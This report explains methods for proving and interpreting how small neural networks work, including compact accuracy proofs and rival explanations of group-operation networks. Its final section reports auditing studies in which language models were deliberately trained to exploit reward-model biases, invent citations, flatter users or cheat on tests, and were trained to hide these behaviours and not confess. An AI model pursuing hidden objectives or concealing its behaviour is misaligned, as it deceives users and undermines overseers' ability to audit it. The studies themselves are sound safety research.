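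The input can affect the output by three routes. First, the attention head compares each number with the last one, which determines how much attention that number gets. Second, the head passes on information about the numbers it attends to. Third, the last number affects the output without going through the head. Because the network is so simple, researchers can multiply the weight matrices along each route to get a table with one entry for every pair of numbers.

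The tables show that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number's attention score rises by 1.24 when the number increases by 1, almost regardless of the last number in the input. The network converts scores into shares of attention by taking exponentials, so each number gets about e^1.24 ≈ 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input (20, 50, 10, 49), the number 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest.

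In the copying table, attending to 50 raises the score of the answer "50" more than that of any other answer. The same is true of other numbers down to about 7. Copying is unreliable below that, but only about one input in 7,000 consists entirely of such small numbers. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy changed from 99.92% to 99.93%.

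### Fewer cases to check

The most direct way to prove the network's exact accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million inputs and count the right answers, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. This requires neither an explanation of the network nor access to its weights, because a black-box user with enough time could submit every input.

The shorter proofs have two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights of any network of this design gives a number no higher than the network's accuracy. The second is that calculation, carried out for a particular network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation, because the argument is short by comparison.

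Splitting the network into its three routes already removes most of the checking. The head's output is a weighted average of what the attended numbers contribute, so it cannot be worse than the worst contribution. In the input (10, 20, 50, 30), the largest number is 50. The last number, 30, needs separate treatment because it affects attention and has its own route to the output. That leaves 10 and 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if the network answers 50 on every simpler sequence containing at most one of these two numbers, such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), it must also answer 50 on the original.

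The calculation therefore has to cover only three values at a time: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations, each with a few possible counts of the third value. The calculation also assumes the least favourable order, which lowers the provable accuracy only slightly because order has little effect. The proof shows that average accuracy is at least 95.31%, and it takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than running every input.

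A still shorter proof uses the whole interpretation. Attention falls off so steeply that numbers well below the largest have almost no influence, so the calculation can treat them all together by using the most harmful contribution that any of them could make. This leaves roughly 64² = 4,096 combinations, again with a few counts for each. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the required gap below the largest number was usually between 1 and 5. About 6.9% of inputs contained a number too close to the largest, and the proof counts those as wrong.

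| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Split the network into three routes | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use the whole interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Use the whole interpretation, without one algebraic trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The trick in the last row deals with quantities that cancel. Suppose one part of a network contributes k and another contributes −k, where k can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 0, but finding the lowest value of each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the total is at least −10. The trick combines the variation that the parts share before finding the lowest value. It doubled the proven accuracy without changing the interpretation.

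A low proven accuracy therefore doesn't show that an explanation is bad, because the proof may have bounded the error too loosely. In another of the 102 proof methods Gross and colleagues tried, a tighter bound on the error in one approximation raised the proven accuracy from 0.0003% to 63.3%.

### What the explanation contributes

The proof that requires no understanding of the network gives the best answer in this example. Understanding the network reduces the computation a proof needs, which matters when there are too many inputs to run. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof based on the three routes took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4%.

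A language model's vocabulary makes the difference even larger. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, and a computer can check a million cases per second. Checking every sequence of four words would mean 50,000⁴ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸ cases and take about 200,000 years. If an explanation reduced this to combinations of three words, the check would take about four years, and if it reduced it to pairs, 42 minutes. But four words is a very short prompt. The unfinished sentence about Mary and John has 13 words and a comma, and there are about 6 × 10⁶⁵ possible texts of that length.

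Random sampling is a better way to estimate average accuracy than these proofs. Gross and colleagues estimated from samples that the networks for 20 numbers were right about 99.5% of the time, which is much closer to their true accuracy than the proven 88.4%. A proof is more useful if the inputs that matter may differ from those in the sample, because its calculation goes through the inputs case by case and can be adapted to any mixture of valid inputs. But it doesn't protect against an opponent who submits only inputs from the cases it failed to certify.

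Another advantage of the proofs is that a mistaken explanation cannot produce a false guarantee. The mathematical argument holds for any weights, so if larger numbers did not get more attention, the calculation would give a lower figure. If a network with random weights is right about once in 64 tries, no valid proof can show that it is right 70% of the time. This is a clear improvement on the saliency maps and feature labels that looked equally good for trained and random networks.

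The theorem is about accuracy, not attention or copying. The explanation only helps the prover decide which inputs to group together. A good bound from that grouping still supports the explanation, because the grouping would have failed if the explanation had been badly wrong. Using the same method of proof across their networks, Gross and colleagues generally obtained better bounds for those whose attention table was closer to the simple pattern in the explanation. In one family of proofs, this closeness accounted for about 41% of the variation in the bounds, and for between 22% and 42% in other versions of the task.

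Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reflect many of the qualities that make an explanation good. Concise explanations allow shorter calculations and accurate ones allow tighter bounds, so researchers have also used these proofs to compare rival explanations. But the bound also depends on the prover's skill with algebra, so two explanations are comparable only if both proofs received similar effort.

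Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no significant new insights about the network. They also treated the weights as exact numbers, although a computer rounds at every step, and they did not bound the effect of this rounding, which they left to later work.

### How small errors make a bound useless

Gross and colleagues compare their proofs to a kind of ablation they call "pessimal ablation", in which the prover assumes that the unexplained parts of a network take whatever values do the most harm. This assumption makes little difference if a single small part is unexplained, but the effects of many small parts can add up. Suppose a network contains 100 unexplained contributions, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is usually between −1 and 1. A prover who cannot show that they are unrelated has to allow for a total of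 10.

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, and one simple pattern in it, "larger numbers get higher scores", is about 600 times as strong as the next. To save work, a prover can calculate the main patterns exactly and only bound what is left over. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the leftover part changes the difference between any two scores in the same row by less than 1.85. By comparison, a score rises by about 7 when the number goes up by 1. The network later divides the scores by √32, which turns this 7 into the 1.24 mentioned above. The actual error is therefore at most about a quarter of that rise and does little harm.

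But someone has to multiply out all four matrices to learn that the error is only 1.85, and the shorter proofs are meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding it:

| How the error is bounded | Bound | Equivalent number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and read off the largest difference | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices and calculate how far the result can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
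| Calculate the stretch for each matrix and multiply the four figures | 43 | 6 |
| Use a quicker but cruder measure of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

The third method gives a higher figure than the second because it assumes that each matrix stretches the error as much as it can, and that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next stretches most. These directions do not line up in the actual network. The last bound is useless because 0 and 63 are only 63 steps apart, so an error of 390 steps would allow the network to give 0 more attention than 63.

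Better mathematics can recover some of the lost precision. A method designed for this problem lowered the bound to 5.67, less than one step, without multiplying out all four matrices. The fastest version of the method gave a bound of 97.

Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up. The errors may just happen to point in unrelated directions. That would be a serious obstacle to proofs about large models, because their example has one layer and GPT-2 small has 12. Ladner and Althoff met a similar problem when they bounded replacement networks and had to check one layer at a time.

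Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with estimates of what typically happens. These estimates might remain informative in deep networks, but they would no longer rule out a rare input on which the errors line up, which may be the input an auditor is worried about.

### Circuits that match the network throughout a region

A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer, which exists for a task like finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply. Proofs about an explanation can avoid this by using the network's own output as the standard. Hadad and colleagues did this for circuits by joining a network and a circuit taken from it into one larger network that feeds both the same input. They then used the verifier to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a region.

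The three-neuron network shows why the region matters. At the input (0.5, 0.4), the full network and the circuit containing only h₁ both give 0.9. If each input can vary by 0.1, the sum can reach 1.1, where the circuit gives 1.1 but the network still gives 0.9. With δ = 0.1, the verifier would reject the circuit because of this 0.2 error.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time. They accept a removal only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit stays within δ throughout the region, with every removed component set to zero. They compare this with an ordinary search that follows the same steps but checks only the sampled images. Besides the digit and traffic-sign networks, they use one that classifies everyday objects and one that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the digit network and,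 in the other three, filters, which detect small visual patterns.

| Network | Components | Average size, ordinary search | Average size, proven circuits | Ordinary circuits that held throughout the region | Time for proven search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
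| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits held throughout the region, as the method guarantees, because it never accepts a removal without a proof. Most of the ordinary circuits failed, although they matched the network on the images used to find them. The proven circuits avoided those failures with only about one to three extra components on average, but finding them took minutes instead of less than a second.

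Each guarantee covers only a batch of three images and images whose pixels differ slightly from one of the three. For the three classifiers, the images in a batch all belonged to the same class. A circuit proven for three pictures of a 7 might therefore fail on a fourth. The proof for a classifier also compares only the score of the correct class, so the circuit could match the network on that score but give another class a higher one.

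A second guarantee covers the replacement values, which can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. The three images stay fixed, while the components outside the circuit can take any set of values that some input in a chosen region would produce. Depending on the network, circuits found by setting the other components to zero passed this test 38% to 58% of the time, and circuits found with average values passed 33% to 63% of the time. The verifier again found circuits of similar size that passed every time, in 3 to 90 minutes. An analyst who uses such a circuit doesn't have to defend a particular replacement value, but still has to choose the region.

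Hadad and colleagues expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether theirs can, and planned to try a one-layer transformer with an MLP block next. They think much of the difficulty is finding a faithful explanation of a large model. Both methods would benefit from faster computers, but Gross and colleagues' method also depends on progress in interpretability.

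### Proven circuits that share no parts

A proof that a circuit matches the network does not show that every part of the circuit is needed, or that no other circuit would do as well. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six components and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network combines the components by "exclusive or", so its output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

v₁ = x₂

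v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, and otherwise 0

v₆ = 0

The components v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The circuit made of v₁, v₂ and v₃ gives the right output for every input, and removing any one of its components breaks it, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop there. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works by itself.

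Hadad and colleagues proved that the one-at-a-time search cannot get stuck in this way if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also gave conditions that guarantee this property, one of which is that values taken from different inputs can always occur together. The three-neuron network does not meet this condition, since h₁ is never 2 while h₂ is 0.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible, despite the worst-case results of Adolfi and colleagues. They look for small groups of components whose removal changes the whole network's output too much. If enlarging a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one component from each of these groups. The smallest number of components that meets this requirement is a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on single images of digits,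 using groups of up to three neurons, some of the circuits they found were exactly this size.

Even the strongest of these guarantees can hold for more than one explanation of the same network. In the six-component example, v₁ alone can be proved to match the network on every input. So can the pair v₂ and v₄, and neither can be removed from the pair without breaking the match. The first circuit passes x₂ straight to the output, while the second combines x₁ with a comparison of the two inputs, and they share no components.

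## How were two conflicting explanations of one kind of network compared?

Proofs can also help researchers choose between conflicting explanations. In 2023 and 2024, three teams examined small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The first two teams disagreed about how the networks do this. The third proposed a new explanation and tested explanations by what it could prove using them.

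### Networks that multiply permutations

A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two of its elements into an element of the set. One element must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, and every element must have another that undoes it. The permutations of three objects form a group. Let P swap the objects in first and second place, and let Q swap those in first and third place. Starting from ABC, Q gives CBA, and P then gives BCA. The product P·Q, which applies Q first, therefore turns ABC into BCA. The order matters, because applying P first gives CAB.

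The disputed networks mostly multiplied permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, and so 14,400 pairs. Each permutation enters the network as an arbitrary code that doesn't show which object goes where. The network first memorises the pairs it trains on and only much later begins to answer the others correctly.

It has a single layer of 128 neurons. For inputs x and y, the score of a possible answer z is

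score(z) = b(z) + Σ uᵢ(z) · max(0, lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)),

where the sum runs over the neurons. Each neuron adds a number for x to a number for y, replaces a negative total with zero, and multiplies the result by a separate weight for each possible answer. The whole network comes down to about 46,000 numbers, and a computer can run it on every input in about two seconds.

### The first account: multiplying matrices

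*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) built on an earlier finding by Nanda and others about networks that add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. Those networks turn each number into a rotation. Rotating by the angle for 100 and then by the angle for 20 has the same effect as rotating by the angle for 7. The score of a candidate answer c to a + b depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for several whole numbers k, and is highest when c is correct.

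A 2×2 matrix can describe a rotation, and Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use other matrices in the same way for other groups. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. In their account, the network works in three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices of the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix of the answer.
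3. For each candidate, it multiplies this matrix by the one that undoes the candidate, then adds up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest for the right answer.

For three objects, the matrices can be grids of zeros and ones in which each row marks where the object now in that place came from. With slashes between the rows, the example becomes

[0 1 0 / 1 0 0 / 0 0 1] · [0 0 1 / 0 1 0 / 1 0 0] = [0 1 0 / 0 0 1 / 1 0 0].

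The result moves the second letter to first place, the third to second and the first to third, which turns ABC into BCA. With these matrices, the trace in the third step equals the number of places where the candidate matches the answer, so BCA scores 3, CBA scores 1 and CAB scores 0.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on permutations of five objects in detail and found two irreducible representations, which cannot be split into smaller ones. The "sign" representation assigns +1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices, which are compressed from the 5×5 grids of zeros and ones. The compression lowers every trace by 1, so the candidates' ranking stays the same.

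The traces of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The two representations also accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights and 94% of that in the output weights. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix of the answer almost exactly from the neurons' activations. When they removed the part of the activations that corresponded to the answer's 4×4 matrix, the loss (the error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is higher than the 4.79 that would result from giving every answer the same score.

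This is strong evidence that the network depends on these representations but weaker evidence that it multiplies matrices. Any network that answers correctly must contain information about the answer, so recovering the answer's matrix from the activations does not show how the neurons produced it. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, the answer's matrix accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in activations, while the matrices of the two inputs accounted for about 77%.

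### The second account: ruling out cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained 128 networks of the same design on permutations of five objects, and another 100 with wider layers on permutations of six. They concluded that the networks do not multiply matrices, except for the +1s and −1s of the sign representation. In their account, the neurons compute facts such as "A is not in first place", and the network rules out candidate answers that conflict with those facts.

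Each such fact holds for a set of permutations called a coset. Among the permutations of three objects, ABC and BAC leave the last place unchanged. Any combination of these two does the same, so they form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Following each of them with Q, which swaps the first and last places, gives CBA and CAB. These two form a coset of the subgroup and are exactly the permutations that put C first.

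A single neuron can help to detect whether A ends up first. It needs one number that depends on where the first step puts A and another that depends on which place the second step uses to fill the front:

| Place | The first step puts A there | The second step fills the front from there |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | −2 |

The total is zero exactly when the places match, which means A ends up first. In the example, Q puts A in third place and P fills the front from second place, so the total is 2 + 0 = 2 and the neuron is active. A is not first in BCA. A second neuron with all the signs reversed covers negative totals.

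Nine detectors of this kind, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any permutation of three objects. If a candidate loses a point for each of its placements that a detector rules out, BCA scores 0, CBA scores −2 and CAB scores −3. The matrix account's scores of 3, 1 and 0 are each 3 points higher, so the two accounts rank the candidates in the same order and by the same margins. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection, and argued that the network's scores match the traces because the network is in effect counting shared cosets.

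To find the cosets, the researchers searched all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects for the one that best fitted each neuron. For the vast majority of neurons, the neuron's values hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that fitted no subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks, and the other two still scored 98% and 99%.

Stander and colleagues rejected the matrix account partly because they could not reproduce some of its evidence. They found no stored matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They also thought the matrix account did not predict several of their observations, including the constant values within cosets. Output weights were strongly correlated between neurons that detected the same coset (81.4% on average) but almost uncorrelated between neurons that detected different cosets of the same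 kind, even though these often used the same representation. When they replaced each negative total with its absolute value instead of zero, the loss fell, as expected if only the difference between zero and nonzero matters.

### A third account that combines the two

Both teams had read every weight, and they agreed that the weights were concentrated on a few representations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons work together. The matrix account did not explain how the network carries out the multiplication step. The coset account did not specify which numbers the neurons should use. In the example above, 2, 1.9 and −3.9 could replace 2, 0 and −2, and the total would still be zero only when A came first, but in some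 other cases it would be as small as 0.1, so a network built this way might make mistakes. The coset account also left out the term b(z), which is large in practice.

Wu and colleagues found a geometric pattern that explains the numbers in the table. For three objects, the pattern uses an equilateral triangle centred on zero and tilted so that its corners are at heights 2, 0 and −2. Each permutation rotates or flips the triangle so that its corners trade places, and 2×2 matrices describe these movements. Apart from a change of sign, the numbers are the heights of one corner after such a movement. They therefore come from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. They also depend only on where that corner goes, so they are constant on a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues proved that any one list of a neuron's input numbers fits this pattern if and only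 if it has both properties.

In the new account, the network also needs neurons for every pair of corners, with equal total weight for each pair, and all the neurons must use the same tilt. In the standard representation of five objects, the corners are five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, so there are 25 pairs. If the pattern holds exactly, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

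This helped explain a puzzling result in the first study, where networks for five objects learned the standard representation more often than another one that also uses 4×4 matrices. The other representation needs at least 10 corners, and therefore 100 pairs, so a complete circuit for it takes four times as many neurons as one for the standard representation. Wu and colleagues knew about this result before they explained it, so it supports their explanation less than a successful prediction would have.

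### Interventions that could not decide

Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is a prime number, this group has no smaller groups inside it apart from the trivial one with a single element, so these networks cannot be using the coset method. The table gives the average accuracy after each change:

| Change to the network | Five objects | 53-hour clock |
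|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace negative totals with their positive size | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had a similar effect in both groups. Even the improvement from using positive sizes, which had seemed specific to cosets, appeared in networks without any useful cosets.

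The improvement comes from a simpler cause, an increase in the size of the network's scores. Replacing a total t with zero when it is negative is the same as computing (t + |t|)/2, where |t| is t without its sign. In the new account, the t/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only |t|/2, so using |t| instead roughly doubles the scores. That makes a network that is already right more confident, which lowers the loss.

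Passing these tests therefore gave the coset account little support, because networks that work differently pass them too.

### Comparing what each explanation can prove

Wu and colleagues then applied the compact-proof method of Gross and colleagues, and Gross himself was one of the authors. Their programs take a network and an explanation of it, and calculate an accuracy that the network is certain to reach:

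1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most that the differences between the real and idealised networks could take away from that lead.
4. Count the inputs on which some of the lead must remain.

If the lead is 10 and the differences can remove at most 6, for example, the real network must give the right answer.

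For the coset account, the program averaged each neuron's input numbers within its cosets and assumed the worst about whatever the account left open. For the new account, the idealised network has the same lead on every input, so the program has to run it only once. Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks for five objects:

| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
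| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The average of 50.4% combines very different results. Using the new account, an accuracy of at least 95% could be proved for 45% of the networks, but nothing could be proved for about half. Using the coset account, nothing could be proved for any network. The right answer did have a lead in that account's idealised networks, but the possible differences between these and the real networks were much larger than the lead. Training networks without the term b(z), which the coset account ignores, did not help.

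Wu and colleagues did not build a separate program for the matrix account, because the account does not describe how the neurons multiply and so they could not build a complete idealised network from it. They therefore argue against the account on the basis of what it leaves out, and did not measure how much it could prove.

The 0% result doesn't show that the coset account is false either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program may have used unnecessary worst-case assumptions, and that turning an informal explanation into a program requires judgement. They also wrote the programs for their own account and its rival. An unreviewed blog post from June 2026, *how a network learns a finite group irreps vs cosets tested*, compared the two earlier accounts on different groups and found that cosets added nothing beyond the representations. Its author did not consider the dispute settled.

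The time saved is modest, and the 0.75 seconds does not include the time spent finding the explanation. Software labelled the neurons several times for each network, and Wu and colleagues kept the labels that gave the highest bound. Choosing labels this way cannot make a bound invalid. The saving should be greater for larger groups because, with the number of neurons fixed, running every input takes time proportional to the cube of the number of elements, while the new program takes time proportional to the square of that number.

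Access to the weights let Wu and colleagues resolve much of the disagreement, although it had not stopped the disagreement from arising. They needed the weights to find the corners, build the idealised networks and bound the differences. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because mathematicians already understood the task completely and the networks were thousands of times smaller than GPT-2 small.

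### The networks that remained unexplained

Wu and colleagues found that the new account did not hold in 45% of the networks for five objects. Some of these networks used different tilts for different neurons. They had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution. Others lacked neurons for some pairs of corners, and Wu and colleagues could only speculate about how they compensated. All 100 networks had both properties that the earlier teams had reported, so those properties alone could not be used to identify the networks that worked differently. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average proven accuracy was 91.7%.

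The account fitted other groups less well, failing for 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five. Wu and colleagues also tried to prove limits on the loss, which would show how confident the networks are as well as how often they are right, but got no meaningful results.

The account also does not predict which representations a particular network will learn. Chughtai and colleagues had found that these varied between networks that differed only in their random starting point. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, says that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives part of the process from theory and concludes that networks trained on sequences of group elements learn representations in order of their importance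 to the task.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied networks whose neurons square their totals instead of replacing negative totals with zero. They proved that, with idealised training on every pair, each neuron almost certainly settles on one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, if the representation uses complex numbers). They also derived a relation between a neuron's input and output weights that Wu and colleagues had found by inspection. For groups in which order doesn't matter, which include addition on a clock but not permutations of five objects, they proved that a neuron almost always settles on the representation that is strongest in it at the start.

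## What has weight access let auditors find or confirm?

Unlike the teams that studied group networks, people who inspect a language model before its release usually don't know the right answer to every input, and they may not know what kind of fault to look for.

To test an existing claim, auditors with the weights can repeat a published measurement under other settings, as Mahale did with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, or try an intervention that the original researchers did not, as Makelov and colleagues did when they patched directions in the same model. They can also search for internal signs of a behaviour they suspect. For example, an auditor who wonders whether a model recognises safety tests can compare its activations during tests with those during ordinary conversations. Such a search may turn up something nobody has claimed, and the auditor then has to establish whether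 it is real.

### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors can uncover a problem that a model conceals. They trained a model to pursue an objective and hide it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

The objective involves reward models. Developers often train a language model to write answers that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. If the reward model has a quirk, the language model can raise its score by exploiting it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do so:

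1. They added invented documents to its training text. The documents discussed a fictional paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others were harmful, such as an aversion to advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences when it answered users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

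To win, an auditor must discover that the model's odd behaviors all exploit known errors in reward models. Noticing one of these behaviors, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, is not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. This shows that auditors could find it, but four teams are too few to compare tools. Teams also differ in skill, and people who have learned the answer can't be tested on it again.

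Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can play the same game many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internals and search its training data won 13% of the time. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers concluded that the interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning. They developed and tested the agents on the same game, so these figures may overstate how often the agents would win with other models.

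### The weights or the training data?

The agents' main interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder, which learns its features from text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on text without those documents, even though they were auditing the same model. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the documents. If so, much of the agents' success came from the training data and not from the weights.

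Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to find the objective without the data, using a tool they call a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation, the usual score is

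fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means perfect rebuilding. The researchers' models scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers kept the descriptions readable by first training both models on summaries written by another version of Claude, and by penalising large departures from that starting point.

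For the audit, the researchers trained this tool on general text without the invented documents. Agents that had only the tool and a chat window could now find the objective. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which labelled adding chocolate as a known reward-model bias. Agents with a sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not reliably benefit from it.

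This is the best evidence from the exercise that a model's internals can reveal something without access to its training data. It has two weaknesses. The tool started as a copy of the model under audit, so its own weights contained traces of the documents. That is legitimate, since an auditor with the weights could do the same, but some of what the tool reported may have come from its own weights rather than from the activation. The researchers also read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this same model had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they read from two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

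The training data alone could also be enough. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. The new tool added nothing in that case. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the second stage and mostly searched there.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

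One hidden objective is little evidence about auditing in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made a larger set of test cases. They gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder method trained the model to copy evasive answers, and the harsher one also penalised confessions. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of preventing confession, 56 in all.

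An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. The run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of the guesses matched the planted behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model and set its instructions. The table shows the overall success rate when it had one further tool:

| Added tool | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
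|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening the auditor supplies, with automated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write many varied prompts. Without that model, the tools did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent hardly used them. In two-thirds of the runs where raw-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

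White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, where the five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations and received the same training. After the harsher training, they reduced success by 3.5 percentage points on models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points on those that had learned from conversations.

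Individual cases varied more. Using chat alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it to features about regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in 8. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, it found the bias in 14. But it did so in 15 runs with either of two automated black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Asking that model to write the user's next message helped, because it wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic.

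Tools that use a model's internals can mislead an auditor. The steering tool, for example, pushes the activations in a direction calculated from the difference between honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often produced confessions to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Other tools found real evidence that the agent failed to use. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

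These results compare tools. They do not show that an auditor is better off without the weights, because anyone who has the weights can run the model on any text and so can also use all the black-box tools. An outsider with only a chat window may be unable to use the most successful black-box tool, which requires sending the model text without the usual chat formatting. The results also come from one fairly small investigating model, and a more capable one might handle noisy evidence better.

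A study of much smaller models also found little benefit from the weights. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra describe models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke, and checked how closely its formula for each model reproduced that model's predictions. For two neural networks, the average R² was 0.951 when GPT-6 Astra could see the weights and 0.947 when it could only submit inputs. These networks have 25 inputs and at most two small hidden layers, so queries can cover their behaviour far more fully than a language model's. The comparison also measures only how well the formulas match the networks' outputs, which is the task queries are best suited to.

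### Findings from inside Claude

Developers can look inside their own models before release, and Anthropic has reported some of what it found. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, has a section on white-box investigations. Anthropic's later pre-release assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoders.

In one case from that assessment, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a natural language autoencoder on one such prompt, and its output mentioned Russian early in the prompt, before the word "vodka" could have suggested it. The model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results led them to suspect faulty training examples, which they confirmed by finding some in the training data where the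 prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

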